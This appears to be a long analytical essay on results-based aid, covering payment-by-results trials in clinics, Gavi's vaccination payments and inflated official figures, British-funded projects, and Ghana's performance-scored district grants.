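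USAID is a good test of whether this works. In February 1995 the secretary of state proposed absorbing the agency into the State Department. Senator Jesse Helms, who compared foreign aid to throwing money down a rat hole, supported the plan. According to Natsios, USAID's administrator, Brian Atwood, feared that resisting the results act would strengthen these opponents' case, so he adopted it early and more thoroughly than the law required. A former budget official said USAID took "a double or triple dose".

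Researchers at George Mason University ranked the performance reports of 24 federal agencies and put USAID's first. Critics still complained that USAID couldn't demonstrate results, and the agency lost 30% of its workforce between 1993 and 1996. It remained a separate agency, but Natsios credits that to Hillary Clinton, then First Lady.

Numbers may have done more for individual programmes. Natsios ran USAID's disaster relief while the agency's inspector general was attacking much of its other work, and he was surprised that relief was never attacked. He later concluded that it was spared because it was popular and fast and had visible, measurable results. Health aid had the same advantages and grew enormously. We can't separate the effect of the figures from the popularity of saving lives, but the figures may well have helped decide which programmes got a larger share of the budget.

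Measurable results didn't save USAID. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled the agency and moved what was left into the State Department. It also cut parts of PEPFAR, which had sent huge amounts of data to Washington. According to *Wasted Investments Looming Crisis* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Physicians for Human Rights, the administration eliminated USAID-supported programmes and parts of PEPFAR in South Africa. It also banned all aid to the country, on the basis of what the group calls spurious claims of white genocide. Patient counts could not have settled that dispute. American money had paid for collecting and cleaning data in South Africa, among other things.

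Britain's experience was similar, though DFID had looked far safer. It had its own cabinet minister, and the law set an aid target of 0.7% of national income. In *Book Review*, Green (2018) wondered whether DFID would stay as insulated from politics as Honig believed. DFID had spent years promoting payment by results as a way to reassure taxpayers, but in 2020 the government merged it into the foreign ministry. The government then cut aid to 0.5% of national income in 2021 and announced in 2025 that it would fall to 0.3% by 2027.

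These cases show that good figures can't protect an aid budget from a government determined to cut it. The figures may still have helped politically. Without them the cuts might have come sooner or gone deeper, and parts of PEPFAR may have survived partly because of its record. This is hard to test because there was no similar agency that didn't count its results. But an agency that accepted some distortion of its work in return for political safety didn't get much safety in the end.

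### Programmes that fail unseen

The neglected work was not necessarily succeeding. If nobody measures what a programme does, it can go on for years without helping anyone, even if the people running it believe in it. USAID once paid for agricultural advisers in several Asian countries, copying a system that had worked in the United States. Its evaluation office then asked hundreds of farmers whether the advice was useful. A large majority said no, and USAID phased the programme out.

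That example should make us cautious about the programmes Natsios himself favours. He defends scholarships partly on the grounds that USAID officers consistently called them the agency's most successful programme, though he also cites internal evaluations that agreed, which are better evidence. Officers also lacked speed and flexibility before the results act, when it could take up to 27 months to get from a new idea to sending someone into the field.

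Measurement also gives the people in charge some control. A World Bank executive director admitted to Honig that setting targets didn't produce what they wanted, but said it was the only way to steer the organisation at all. A review of *Navigation by Judgment* on a website for evaluators suggests why people in charge tend to control too tightly. Others are likely to notice the mistakes that loose control allows, but usually nobody notices the useful work that tight control prevents. Excessive measurement can therefore do hidden harm, just as unmeasured programmes can.

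The farmers' answers were also measurements, but evaluators collected them to find out whether the advice worked, and no yearly target depended on them. Staff and budget cuts weakened the USAID office that had done this work, and Randall Tobias, who had run PEPFAR before taking charge of foreign aid, later abolished it. In theory, his new system of standard indicators replaced it.

Similarly, evaluators of payment by results often don't check what happened to services the schemes didn't pay for. Dijkstra found this even in health, the sector with the most rigorous studies.

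## Did payment by results produce better results?

Payment by results is fairly easy to test, unlike USAID's reporting rules, which nobody could run an experiment on. A health ministry can offer bonuses to clinics in some districts but not others, then survey both a couple of years later. Ministries have done this many times since the mid-2000s, often with World Bank money. Of the 48 studies in Dijkstra's review, 29 are about health, five about education, two about energy and one about water.

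The studies disagree, partly because some are much better designed than others. Dijkstra describes a statistical review by Ogundeji and colleagues (2016) of 96 studies from rich and poor countries. About 70% of the measured results were positive, though very small. Weaker studies were 24 times as likely to report a benefit as randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the bonuses.

Weak study designs make payment by results look more effective than it is. Many evaluations compare the same clinics before and after the bonuses start, at a time when health care is improving anyway. *Money for Nothing* (Huillery and Seban, 2017) found that in one district of the Democratic Republic of Congo, the share of births in a health facility rose from 71% to 82% in about three years in areas where clinics received no bonuses. A before-and-after study of the bonus clinics nearby would probably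 have found a similar rise and attributed it to the bonuses. Clinics that earn bonuses also tend to receive more money overall, and they have a reason to keep fuller records. In the Congolese district, they were more likely to write up each consultation, so their registers could show more patients even if the actual number had not risen.

The figure of 24 may not hold everywhere. Duvendack (2022), whose work Dijkstra also describes, reviewed 81 studies from low- and middle-income countries and found that weak and strong designs gave similar results. She still thought the results were probably too favourable, because many studies measured outputs and lacked independent checks on the figures.

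### Opposite results in Rwanda and Congo

Basinga, Gertler and colleagues (2011), in *Effect on maternal and child health services in Rwanda*, compared 80 health facilities that started receiving bonuses in 2006 with 86 that stayed on ordinary budgets for another 23 months. The second group's budgets went up by the average bonus, so that extra money alone couldn't explain better results in the first group. Each service had a price, and the government multiplied a facility's earnings by a quality score between 0 and 1.

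| Service | Payment | Estimated effect of the bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Birth in the facility | $4.59 | Up 8 percentage points, or 23% |
| Check-up for a child under two | $0.18, plus $1.83 for referring a malnourished child | Up 12 points, or 56% |
| Check-up for a child aged two to four | The same | Up 11 points, or 132% |
| Tetanus vaccination in pregnancy | $0.46 | Up 5 points, or 7% (borderline significance) |
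| Four prenatal visits | $0.37 | No clear change |
| Full course of childhood vaccines | $0.92 | No clear change |

The gains were largest where the work paid well or took little effort. A nurse could recommend a facility birth to a woman who had already come for prenatal care, and earn $4.59 for the facility. Getting the same woman to make four prenatal visits paid only 37 cents, and the nurse had to reach her much earlier in her pregnancy. Child check-ups also increased, though each paid only 18 cents. Almost half of Rwandan children had stunted growth, so many of these visits could also earn the referral payment. Vaccination required several visits over a year, and a national campaign was already raising vaccination rates in both groups.

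Prenatal care also became slightly more thorough, perhaps because the quality score affected every payment. Basinga and colleagues didn't report whether mothers and children were healthier.

The experiment was less random than planned. Just before it began, the government redrew the district boundaries, and eight districts had to switch groups. Only 19 districts took part. At the start, 8% of the older children in the bonus areas had recently had a check-up, compared with 14% elsewhere, so some of the 132% increase may have been catching up.

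The Congolese trial had a stronger design. Huillery and Seban randomly assigned 96 areas, containing 152 facilities, to either fixed payments or payments per patient. Facilities in both groups received an average of about $550 a month. After two years, 44% of people in the per-patient areas had visited a health facility in the past year, compared with 50% in the fixed-payment areas. Among women who had recently been pregnant, 69% had received prenatal care in the per-patient areas, compared with 79% in the fixed-payment areas. There was no clear difference in facility births or vaccinations, and young children in the per-patient areas weighed slightly less for their age.

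Surveyors who arrived unannounced found 65% of staff at work in the bonus clinics and 58% in the fixed-payment clinics. The bonus clinics also did more to advertise the services that earned money, and cut their fees to attract patients. But fees supplied about half of a typical clinic's income, so the cuts left the bonus clinics with 42% less total revenue than the fixed-payment clinics. Their staff took home about a third less, and their equipment was scarcer and in worse condition.

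Huillery and Seban suspect that low prices and heavy promotion made people think the care was poor. More people in the bonus areas said they stayed away because they saw no benefit in going. This fits the explanation, but patients may instead have noticed the missing equipment. In the published version of the study, Huillery and Seban (2021) call the fall in use slight and the staff's efforts misplaced. Fangwa, Flammer and colleagues (2023) argue that bonuses need to come with audits and feedback, so that staff learn what would improve their results.

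After the payments stopped, attendance stayed at 57% in the fixed-payment clinics but fell to 45% in the former bonus clinics. This fits the idea that rewards erode motivation, but staff in the bonus clinics were also earning less, which may explain part of the drop.

Congo's scheme was an unusually harsh version of the method. It spent 43 cents per resident a year, while similar schemes elsewhere spent two or three dollars. The total budget was also fixed, so if every clinic attracted more patients, the payment per patient fell. The trial is good evidence that bonuses can backfire, but a better-funded scheme might not have had the same result.

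### Bonuses against unconditional money

Cochrane, an organisation known for strict reviews of medical evidence, has tried to make sense of such conflicting results. Its review, *Paying for performance to improve the delivery of health interventions* (Diaconu, Falconer and colleagues, 2021), examined 59 studies. Compared with ordinary care, payment for performance may have slightly improved most of the health outcomes measured. When the comparison group received some other help, usually extra funding, there was little or no difference. Effects on how many people used services were inconsistent. Quality of care probably improved, particularly where a scheme rewarded it directly. According to Dijkstra, the reviewers had low certainty in most of this evidence.

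The choice of comparison matters so much because performance-based financing gives a clinic other things besides a bonus, such as control of a budget, and these could improve care without the bonus. In many poor countries, the health ministry hires the staff and buys the drugs, and a rural clinic has no budget of its own. If its blood-pressure cuff breaks, the nurse may have to wait for the ministry to send another.

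Some governments therefore tested a third arrangement, called direct facility financing, which keeps everything except the bonuses and the checks that go with them.

| What the clinic gets | Business as usual | Unconditional money | Bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own operating budget | No | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom to decide how to spend it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Closer supervision and community involvement | No | Yes | Yes |
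| Payments that depend on verified results | No | No | Yes |

A government can learn whether the whole package works by comparing the last column with the first. Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of the incentive, provided both groups receive similar amounts of money.

The World Bank report *Improving Effective Coverage in Health* (de Walque, Kandpal and colleagues, 2022) pooled data from the five countries that had tried both bonuses for results and unconditional money: Cameroon, Nigeria, Rwanda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Both often did notably better than business as usual. Bonuses led to more births in health facilities than unconditional money did, but brought no additional gain on the other measures, including prenatal and postnatal care, measles vaccination and contraception.

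The largest of these tests took place in Nigeria. Khanna, Loevinsohn and colleagues, in *Decentralized facility financing versus performance-based payments in primary health care*, studied 571 facilities in 52 districts, which the government had randomly assigned to performance bonuses or unconditional funding. The bonus districts received $3.49 in extra funding per resident each year, and the others $1.74. The extra money should have favoured the bonuses, but the World Bank's summary of the findings, *Programs that directly finance frontline facilities can support impactful health financing reform* (2022), describes unconditional funding as equally effective at half the cost.

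The business-as-usual districts in Nigeria were in other states, and *The effects of decentralized financing and funding levels* explains that researchers chose them because they resembled the rest. Only the choice between bonuses and unconditional money was random, so comparing those two gives stronger evidence than comparing either with business as usual.

Facility births may have responded because the price paid for them was high. A Nigerian facility could earn $12 for a birth, but only $1.20 for a prenatal visit and 80 cents for a fully vaccinated child. Rwanda's prices had a similar pattern. A high price may also work partly by showing what the ministry considers important, and de Walque and colleagues cite evidence for this from Argentina and Nigeria. If so, a ministry might get some of the same effect by stating its priorities clearly, without paying for bonuses and inspections.

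### Why the incentive added so little

The World Bank report also offers an explanation for the weak results. Researchers watched prenatal consultations in five African countries and found that staff carried out only about 50 to 60% of the steps in the World Health Organization's essential protocol. They then checked whether staff had the knowledge and equipment to do the steps they missed. Staff could have done at most about a third of the missed steps. They lacked the knowledge or supplies for the rest, and a bonus can't easily fix that.

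Suppose a clinic completes 55% of the protocol. Even an incentive that persuaded staff to do everything they were able to do would close only a third of the remaining 45-point gap, bringing the clinic to 70%. A larger bonus wouldn't get it any further unless the clinic could also buy test kits and train its staff.

The bonus schemes in Cameroon and Nigeria improved equipment and supplies the most, which the money could buy with or without an incentive. They had little effect on the steps that staff were able to perform but skipped, and where the effect was clear, staff in the bonus clinics skipped more of them. This may partly reflect what the ministries chose to pay for, since some of the earlier schemes had rewarded only the quality of the facilities. In Kyrgyzstan, training on anatomical models improved the quality of care among staff who received no performance pay.

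Paying for each service can also encourage services that nobody needs. The researchers found some unnecessary care in all five countries, such as tetanus injections for pregnant women whose vaccination records nobody had checked. De Walque and colleagues report limited evidence that performance pay makes this worse, not enough to tell how often it happens.

Checking the results also costs money. By one estimate in the report, verification takes up to a third of a programme's administrative costs, though inspectors can save a lot by concentrating on the clinics most likely to misreport. In Afghanistan, where a trial of bonuses found no significant increase in services, verification took 23% of total spending. According to Salehi's (2020) thesis, which Dijkstra reviews, each year of healthy life gained there cost $1,241, far more than the $349 that would have been good value.

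Governments can also give poor families vouchers for care, or cash on condition that they use certain services. A meta-analysis in the World Bank report found that bonuses, vouchers and conditional cash all raised the use of maternal and child health services, typically by a modest 2 to 7 percentage points. Their effects differed significantly only for prenatal visits, where conditional cash did best.

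The World Bank had helped promote performance-based financing, and more than $2.5 billion had gone into such projects in low-income countries. Its own economists had little reason to play down the benefits, so their doubts are more credible. But they mainly studied poor countries with centralised health systems. They think performance pay may make more sense where clinics already have adequate budgets and control how the money is spent.

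Replacing bonuses with unconditional money also raises a political objection. De Walque and colleagues think the link to results probably attracted donors who would otherwise have given less. If that is right, a clinic that gives up its bonuses may not get the same money unconditionally. We can't learn from the trials how often this would happen, because both kinds of funding were already available when they began.

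### Britain's eight projects

Clist studied eight projects that Britain had wholly or partly funded, at a total cost of about £1.7 billion. They paid governments, charities and firms for results in health, education and job training. He found that their record of success and failure was broadly similar to that of other aid. In several projects, including Gavi and the education projects in Ethiopia and Rwanda, the figures that triggered payment were a poor guide to what had changed.

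He also found little sign of the innovation that supporters had promised. For example, in the Girls' Education Challenge, a £355 million programme in 18 countries, 15 of the 37 projects tied part of a charity's payment to girls' results, usually in reading and mathematics. Interviews with staff suggested that this made charities focus more on learning, which some staff described as a big change. It also made charities more cautious. About 10% of the money was at risk, and someone at one charity called the threat of losing it a "sword hanging over our heads". The charities generally preferred a safe approach to an experiment that might fail.

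This is roughly what the theory predicts when a small organisation bears a large risk. Britain made the problem worse by keeping many of its usual controls. Some staff said changing a project's budget or planned outputs took so long that it discouraged them from adapting. They had taken on the risk of payment by results without much of the freedom meant to come with it. The evidence on girls' learning was weaker, because the charities commissioned their own evaluations and hadn't assigned the comparison groups at random.

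Evaluations of the World Bank's health fund in Argentina, Afghanistan, Cameroon, Zambia and Zimbabwe commonly found that clinics gained more control over their own affairs. Unconditional funding can give clinics similar control, so this finding supports letting them manage money, whether or not the funding depends on results.

Clist concludes that donors should choose between two versions of payment by results. In the small version, the donor uses a modest payment to draw attention to a specific bottleneck, with a simple measure that is cheap to check. In the big version, the donor offers a large reward over many years for progress on an excellent measure of the final goal, and lets the recipient decide how to reach it. Projects that fall between the two tend to do worse than ordinary aid. The evidence for the small version is mixed, and Clist found no example of the big one.

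Supporters can therefore say that nobody has properly tested their idea. Clist accepts this, but thinks it naive to blame donors for failing to carry out the pure version. A donor under pressure to spend its budget and account for it every year will find it hard to wait a decade for results, or to withhold money when they don't appear. These pressures affect all aid, and payment by results doesn't remove them.

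His sample may also be too favourable, because he could include only projects with some evaluation. That left out at least one conspicuous failure, a malaria programme in Tanzania that Britain had stopped supporting after suspicions of fraud.

### Where the method worked

One of the best results comes from northern Uganda. Britain paid private non-profit clinics there for better performance, while similar clinics in a neighbouring region received ordinary funding. An evaluation by Valadez and colleagues (2015), described by Clist, found that the clinics paid by results earned 50% of the available performance points, against 20% in the comparison region. The evaluation allowed for differences between the regions at the start. But the regions were not assigned at random, and the points seem to measure the same sort of clinical performance the scheme rewarded.

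The results of Nepal's Employment Fund were closer to what people wanted. The fund paid organisations to train young people, and part of the payment depended on whether the trainees had work three and six months later. Trainees were 15 to 16 percentage points more likely to have a job outside farming than people who received no training. Their average monthly income rose by 72%, or 921 rupees (about $12), from a starting point of 1,272 rupees. The gains were larger for women.

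The Fund paid more for trainees from disadvantaged groups, which gave the organisations less reason to pick only people who would have found jobs anyway. Researchers saw no obvious sign of such selection. The evaluation is good evidence that the programme helped, but it can't show how much the payment terms contributed. An equally good training programme might have done as well if it had been paid for up front.

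A few other schemes succeeded by adjusting the reward. In the Argentine province of Misiones, the government tripled the payments to clinics, and the improvement lasted. Armenia paid bonuses for primary care based on 27 indicators, and more people used the clinics. Dijkstra attributes this partly to patients' freedom to choose a clinic, which made clinics compete, and partly to regular changes in the indicators. These changes kept the scheme in line with national priorities and made it harder to game.

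Payment by results may be best suited to water and energy connections. Under a common arrangement called output-based aid, a firm connects a poor household, and the donor then pays the difference between the full cost and what the household can afford. The World Bank counted 32 output-based aid projects in 2003 and 131 by 2010, though these figures include other services, such as health and transport. Dijkstra concludes that payment by results seems to be good at getting commercial firms to serve poor people, particularly where the result is tangible and easy to check.

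Fewer studies support this conclusion than the one about health, and they seldom measured side effects or compared costs with other approaches. But the reasoning is easier to accept here than for clinics, because a firm may have no other reason to serve poor households, while a nurse who already wants her patients to recover may need medicines more than a bonus.

Dijkstra concludes from all 48 studies that payment by results has worked in some circumstances but that its general value is far from certain. She thinks it is more likely to work with independent checks, flexible indicators and the involvement of everyone affected. Technical help also often made schemes more effective, which makes it harder to attribute their results to the incentive.

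### Did staff neglect unrewarded work?

The multitask model predicts that busy staff will take time from work that earns no bonus. Several evaluations looked for this in clinics and found little of it. In Zimbabwe, researchers checked several services that earned no bonus, and none declined. In Congo, clinics paid by results held 106 preventive sessions a year for rewarded services, compared with 74 at clinics on fixed payments. They held no fewer sessions for unrewarded services (32, compared with 27). Diaconu and colleagues concluded that payment for performance probably has few or no harmful side effects of this kind, though only a minority of the 59 studies they reviewed had looked for them.

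These findings count against the idea that rewards always displace other work. They are weaker evidence against the multitask model, at least in Congo, where staff had time to spare. Before the trial, health workers there saw about seven patients a day, and Huillery and Seban describe them as far from overworked. They could run more sessions on prenatal care without cutting sessions on HIV prevention.

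The studies that did find harm fit the same pattern. In another review that Dijkstra describes, Singh and colleagues (2021) found that seven of 117 studies reported harm to unrewarded activities. Two of the seven concluded that such harm was more likely at small facilities with too few staff. In Tanzania, interviews suggested that staff attitudes and service had improved in maternal and child care but not elsewhere. Some Rwandan health workers said they had to choose between care a patient needed and care that earned money.

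The Zimbabwean result is weaker than it first appears. The bonuses had little effect even on the services they rewarded, so we wouldn't expect them to displace much other work. Clist notes that we can't tell what larger bonuses would have done.

Most of these checks also counted whole services, such as visits or sessions. The extra omissions in Cameroon and Nigeria happened during consultations, where a nurse can see as many patients as before but do less for each one.

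## Did the numbers stay accurate once money depended on them?

A count of visits can also include visits that never took place. In the strongest trials, the researchers did their own household surveys, and the answers didn't affect any clinic's pay. But donors who pay for results usually rely on figures from the people they are paying, who have a reason to overstate what they did. The best way to check for this is to compare those figures with a second source that measures the same thing but doesn't affect anyone's payment.

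Health ministries count vaccinations by adding up the doses their clinics report, and these totals can be checked against household surveys that ask mothers whether their children have been vaccinated.

### Twenty dollars a child

In the early 2000s, Gavi ran a scheme that paid governments for each additional child they reported as vaccinated. According to Dijkstra, a country received a fixed sum for the first two years, based on the estimated cost of reaching a certain number of extra children. From the third year, it received $20 for every vaccinated child above its starting level. A child counted as vaccinated after the third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP3). Governments supplied the figures, which had to pass an audit, but Dijkstra cites a good deal of evidence that the audits worked badly.

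*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared official figures with survey estimates for 193 countries. The table shows global DTP3 coverage from Gavi's launch in 1999 to 2006.

| | At Gavi's launch | 2006 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official reports | 81% | 90% | 9 |
| Household surveys | 69% | 74% | 5 |
| Gap between them | 12 points | 16 points | 4 |

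Most of the gap existed before Gavi had paid anyone. Gavi paid for increases in coverage, so if a ministry had always overstated coverage by 12 points, the error would have cancelled out and left the payments about right. Gavi overpaid only where the exaggeration grew.

In the countries that joined Gavi's payment scheme, the gap between official and surveyed vaccination figures grew a lot. Their governments reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, while surveys implied 7.4 million. Gavi paid $290 million, when the survey figures would have justified about $150 million, so each additional child found by the surveys cost it roughly $39. Of the 51 countries, 39 overstated their increase, six of them by a factor of four and another ten by a factor of more than two, while eight understated theirs. In Niger and Mali, official coverage was almost 100%, but surveys put it closer to 50%.

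The University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), a press release about the study, blamed the payments for over-reporting in two out of three countries. The number of countries that over-reported doesn't show that the payments were the cause, because official and survey figures often disagree even where nobody is paying for results. A commentary from the Center for Global Development, the think tank that devised cash on delivery, noted that official figures exceed survey figures in rich countries too. Some mothers forget a dose, which makes the survey figure too low, and some health workers vaccinate the same child twice or tick the box without giving the injection, which makes the official figure too high, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between.

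The Center for Global Development, a think tank, had an obvious reason to defend payment by results, but it accepted that official figures were too optimistic and suggested penalties for persistent gaming. Another of its commentaries said that honest officials with few resources might simply have counted badly, or that both sources might contain very large errors.

### How much of the exaggeration was due to the reward?

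Mothers' faulty recall and poor record-keeping should distort the figures about as much after a payment scheme starts as before. So Lim and colleagues also checked whether the gap between the two sources was linked to the presence of Gavi's scheme, after adjusting for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them. They concluded that the payments led to over-reporting.

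*The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2014) reached the same conclusion by comparing official statistics with independent household surveys in several African countries. Over-reporting of DTP3 clearly increased after Gavi introduced the payments. Both studies would still be misleading if something else had changed at the same time. Ministries calculate coverage by dividing the doses given by the estimated number of infants. If, for example, that estimate comes from an old census and the population is growing, official coverage will drift upwards without anyone cheating.

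Sandefur and Glassman found a similar pattern in primary schools, but there schools misled the national government. Some African countries had replaced school fees with a grant for each pupil, which gave schools a reason to report more pupils. As a result, official enrolment figures diverged from survey estimates. A donor who suspected a ministry of cheating would be suspecting the wrong party, since the ministry may have passed on exactly what its schools told it.

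*Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage*, published in 2017, provides the best evidence on the other side. It compared official figures for DTP3 and four other vaccines with 71 recent country surveys. Official coverage was typically 26 to 30% above survey coverage for every vaccine, and the pattern was much the same whether or not a country was eligible for Gavi's money. DTP3 was not the most exaggerated, though it should have been if the reward had caused most of the exaggeration.

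This is a good test of whether DTP3 figures are unusually bad, and it suggests they aren't, but it is a weaker test of how Gavi's payments affected the figures in the early 2000s. The study compared vaccines with one another rather than comparing figures from before and after the payments. Gavi had also ended the $20 scheme by 2014, so some of its effect may have faded. A health worker who invents a DTP3 dose may well invent the other injections due at the same visit, since a record with only one of them would look odd. In that case, a reward for one vaccine would inflate the figures for several.

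The two sets of findings can both be right. Old population estimates and careless records probably explain most of the exaggeration for all vaccines, and the $20 payments seem to have added to it. Even a modest addition was expensive because Gavi paid for the increase in the reported figure.

There is only weak evidence that the scheme led to many more vaccinations, which might have made the overpaying tolerable. An evaluation from 2010, cited by Dijkstra, found that the funding was associated with higher coverage only in countries where coverage started between 65% and 80%. Clist describes a later study by Dykstra and colleagues (2015), which compared countries just above and just below the income limit for Gavi's support, about $1,000 a person. Countries on either side should be very similar apart from the money. The study found no robust effect on vaccination, though it provides little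 evidence about countries far poorer than that.

### Stricter checks at Gavi

Gavi had audited countries' data in 2002 and 2003, and still ended up paying for millions of children whom the surveys couldn't find. As late as 2013, its rules merely encouraged countries with large discrepancies to invest in better data. Fan and McQueston (2014), in *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification*, describe the stricter rules that followed:

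- Every country receiving a grant needed an independent way to assess the quality of its official data, and could use some of the grant to pay for it.
- Every country had to hold two household surveys every five years.
- If two estimates of coverage differed by more than 5%, the country had to explain why and plan improvements.

These rules made payments depend partly on a source that had no reward attached to it. They still left some room for error. In a country with a million infants, a gap of five percentage points is 50,000 children, for whom the old scheme would have paid $1 million. Because there were two surveys every five years, some payments also relied on figures that no new survey had checked. Fan and McQueston wondered whether the rules would make official data more accurate or just reveal how inaccurate it was.

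Clist quotes a 2016 assessment that found Gavi's payments for 2014 to 2016 had not improved coverage or data quality as intended. Most of the money rewarded countries that already had coverage above 90% for keeping it there.

Later data also suggest that the numbers became less accurate. The World Health Organization and UNICEF review governments' vaccination figures each year and correct those they don't believe. According to the Center for Global Development's *Routine Vaccination Data Is Becoming Systematically Biased Toward Optimism*, the average correction in 1999 was less than one percentage point, because upward and downward changes nearly cancelled out. By 2017 the reviewers were cutting the poorest countries' figures by an average of six points. They lowered more than a quarter of those countries' estimates by at least ten points and raised only 1% of them by that much.

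The think tank says it doesn't know why this happened. The reviewers may have become stricter while the data stayed the same. The figures cover only the first three years after Gavi changed its rules, and they include vaccines and countries that earned no reward. Even so, they make it hard to argue that years of results-based funding had taught health ministries to count more accurately.

Supporters of payment by results expected recipients to take more care over their statistics, and thought checking results would cost less than tracking every purchase. Clist calls this optimism naive. In the eight British-funded projects he studied, he found no sign that checks carried out for a contract had improved a country's ordinary data. Where the contract relied on that ordinary data, as with Gavi and the education projects in Ethiopia and Rwanda, there was evidence that the data had become less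 reliable.

### Bad measures without fraud

Clist found few signs of outright cheating in the eight projects, although most of the evaluations looked for it. But a donor can pay for an honestly reported increase in the measured result and still not learn whether people are better off.

In Ethiopia, the pass rate in the exam tied to payments rose markedly, although it was meant to stay fixed. DFID looked into the 2014–15 results and found that the national exam agency had changed its statistical method for calculating pass rates. Britain therefore paid more for a supposed improvement in quality that came from the new method. Clist doesn't suggest that anyone changed the method to earn the money, and an auditor who recounted the passes would have found the reported number correct.

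Rwanda's government asked for part of its payment to depend on how many teachers were proficient in English, a sensible goal that was closer to good teaching than the number of pupils who sat an exam. But teachers took a different test under different conditions in the later year, so nobody could tell whether their English had improved, and DFID still paid on the results. The evaluators had better data on how many pupils completed each stage of school, and found that the agreement had no consistent effect on completion. Clist considers this finding particularly strong because the evaluators' statistical model predicted completion very accurately on data that wasn't used to build it.

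Britain spent £38.5 million on a reproductive health programme in Pakistan that paid charities according to three measures of the services they provided. The programme's own data looked good, it was meeting its targets, and an independent midterm review was positive. Clist describes a later evaluation by Witter and colleagues (2016), which compared the programme's areas with similar areas outside it. On most indicators, the programme's areas had done no better or had done worse, and DFID, the British aid department, said it was surprised.

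The charities may have counted their services perfectly, but only a comparison with areas outside the programme could show what would have happened without it. The favourable mid-term review also shows that an independent reviewer can still be misled if they look only at whether a programme has met its targets.

Clist points out that many of the flawed measures looked good when donors chose them, often to the leading supporters of payment by results. The Girls' Education Challenge originally rewarded school attendance as well as learning, but attendance proved so hard to measure that in 2014 the programme let charities drop it from their contracts.

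### Ghana's district grants

In 2008 Canada, Denmark, France and Germany joined Ghana's government in setting up a fund for the country's district councils, which Janus (2014) describes in *Real innovation or second-best solution?* The fund spent 12% of its money on training and similar help for every district. Another 20% went to districts that met a set of minimum conditions, such as preparing annual accounts and holding at least three assembly meetings with minutes. The remaining 68% also went only to those districts, in amounts that depended on their scores on a longer list. There were more than 60 indicators in all. The fund supplied about 15% of an average district's budget, and councils could spend most of it as they chose.

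Almost all the indicators measured whether a council had followed the rules for running itself. The donors considered measuring services such as schooling, but thought this would be too complicated and that much of it was outside the councils' control.

The scores then rose quickly.

| Year of assessment | Districts that met the minimum conditions | Average performance score |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 50 of 138 (36%) | 45% |
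| 2009 | 134 of 170 (78%) | 61% |
| 2011 | 159 of 170 (94%) | 71% |
| 2012 | 164 of 170 (96%) | 84% |
| 2013 | 164 of 170 (96%) | 82% |

Some of this improvement was real. At the start, few districts could produce financial reports, and many were five to ten years behind with them, but they caught up. The grants also paid for a lot of building. KfW Development Bank's *District development facility, Phase I & II, Ghana* (2021) counted 3,537 projects, many of them schools, in 210 districts. About 90% of the projects its evaluators checked had no defects or only very minor ones, and nearly all were in use. KfW, a German state bank, had put Germany's money into the fund, so it was judging its own project when it rated the grants successful.

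The same evaluation contains the clearest evidence of false records, and KfW had no reason to invent it. When a district had no minutes of a required meeting, because nobody had taken any or because the meeting hadn't happened, officials often wrote them afterwards. The practice was common enough to have a name, "cooking of facts". Interviews in 16 districts confirmed it several times, but KfW mentions only one district that was caught, in 2012, and excluded from a round of grants.

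The assessors were consultants who spent two or three days in each district and usually announced their visits in advance, so they had little chance of spotting meeting minutes written the week before. The ministry of local government hired them, often used the same people again, and had no effective system to stop them from assessing the same districts each time. It also wanted as many districts as possible to qualify, particularly around elections. The consultants earned nothing directly from high scores, but they depended on the ministry for future work.

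By 2013 nearly every district was passing, and the donors and the government began to make the conditions harder. For 2018, after further changes and some new indicators, only 57% of districts passed. Councils may have learned to meet particular requirements without becoming much better run, or the new test may just have been harder. As with the English tests in Rwanda, we can't measure improvement by comparing results from two different tests.

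### What a correlation of 0.11 can show

Ghana also has a measure with no grant money attached, the District League Table, which ranks districts on education, health, water and sanitation, security and governance. According to Dijkstra, Sabbi and Stroh (2020) compared it with the scores used for the grants in *The "Numbers Game"*. Across 216 districts, the correlation was only 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Differences in the grant scores therefore account for about 1% of the differences in the League Table. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.24.

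Sabbi and Stroh then studied three districts that had high grant scores, though two ranked very low in the League Table. In one district, nobody was interested in the required meetings, but officials held them and took minutes to satisfy the indicator. In another, officials wrote minutes for a meeting that never took place. An assessor reading the minutes would have given both districts the same credit.

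The correlation doesn't prove that the grants failed or that most districts cheated. The League Table measures social development, which depends on much more than a council's conduct. Chachu, Danquah and Gisselquist (2023), in *Subnational governance in Ghana*, note that some studies judge councils by exam results, although central government trains and assigns the teachers. A poor district with an excellent council may still have worse schools than a rich district with a bad one. The comparison also measures districts' level of development rather than how much it had changed, so the correlation could be close to zero even if the grants had improved services equally everywhere.

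The scheme's success may also have weakened the correlation. When almost every district passes and the average score is above 80%, the remaining differences between districts are small and may be mostly luck. A comparison in 2008, when scores varied much more, might have shown a stronger correlation. The League Table is also an imperfect standard because it relies on government data, some of which may be poor.

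Still, the League Table is reliable enough for another measure to correlate with it. Chachu and colleagues built an index of council performance from the grant score, local revenue, the number of pupils per primary school and the quality of each council's reporting. The index had a moderate positive correlation with the League Table in 157 districts. Some overlap between the two is likely because the index includes a measure of schooling, but the result suggests that a broader measure of councils can track services better than the grant score did.

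The low correlation does prove the narrower point that nobody could use a district's grant score to tell whether its people had good services. The donors had never promised that the score would measure services, but they hoped better administration would improve them, and they couldn't use the score to check whether it did.

Chachu and colleagues also give more direct evidence about administration. One minimum condition required districts to produce progress reports on their annual plans, and in most years up to 2016 more than 90% of districts met all the conditions. Yet Ghana's planning commission found that about 93% of districts followed none of its reporting formats for 2016. The researchers checked 210 districts' annual reports for that year for 14 basic measures, such as water coverage and the number of children per kindergarten. More than half the reports contained two or fewer. Producing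 a report was probably enough to pass, but most of the reports would have been little use to anyone running a district.

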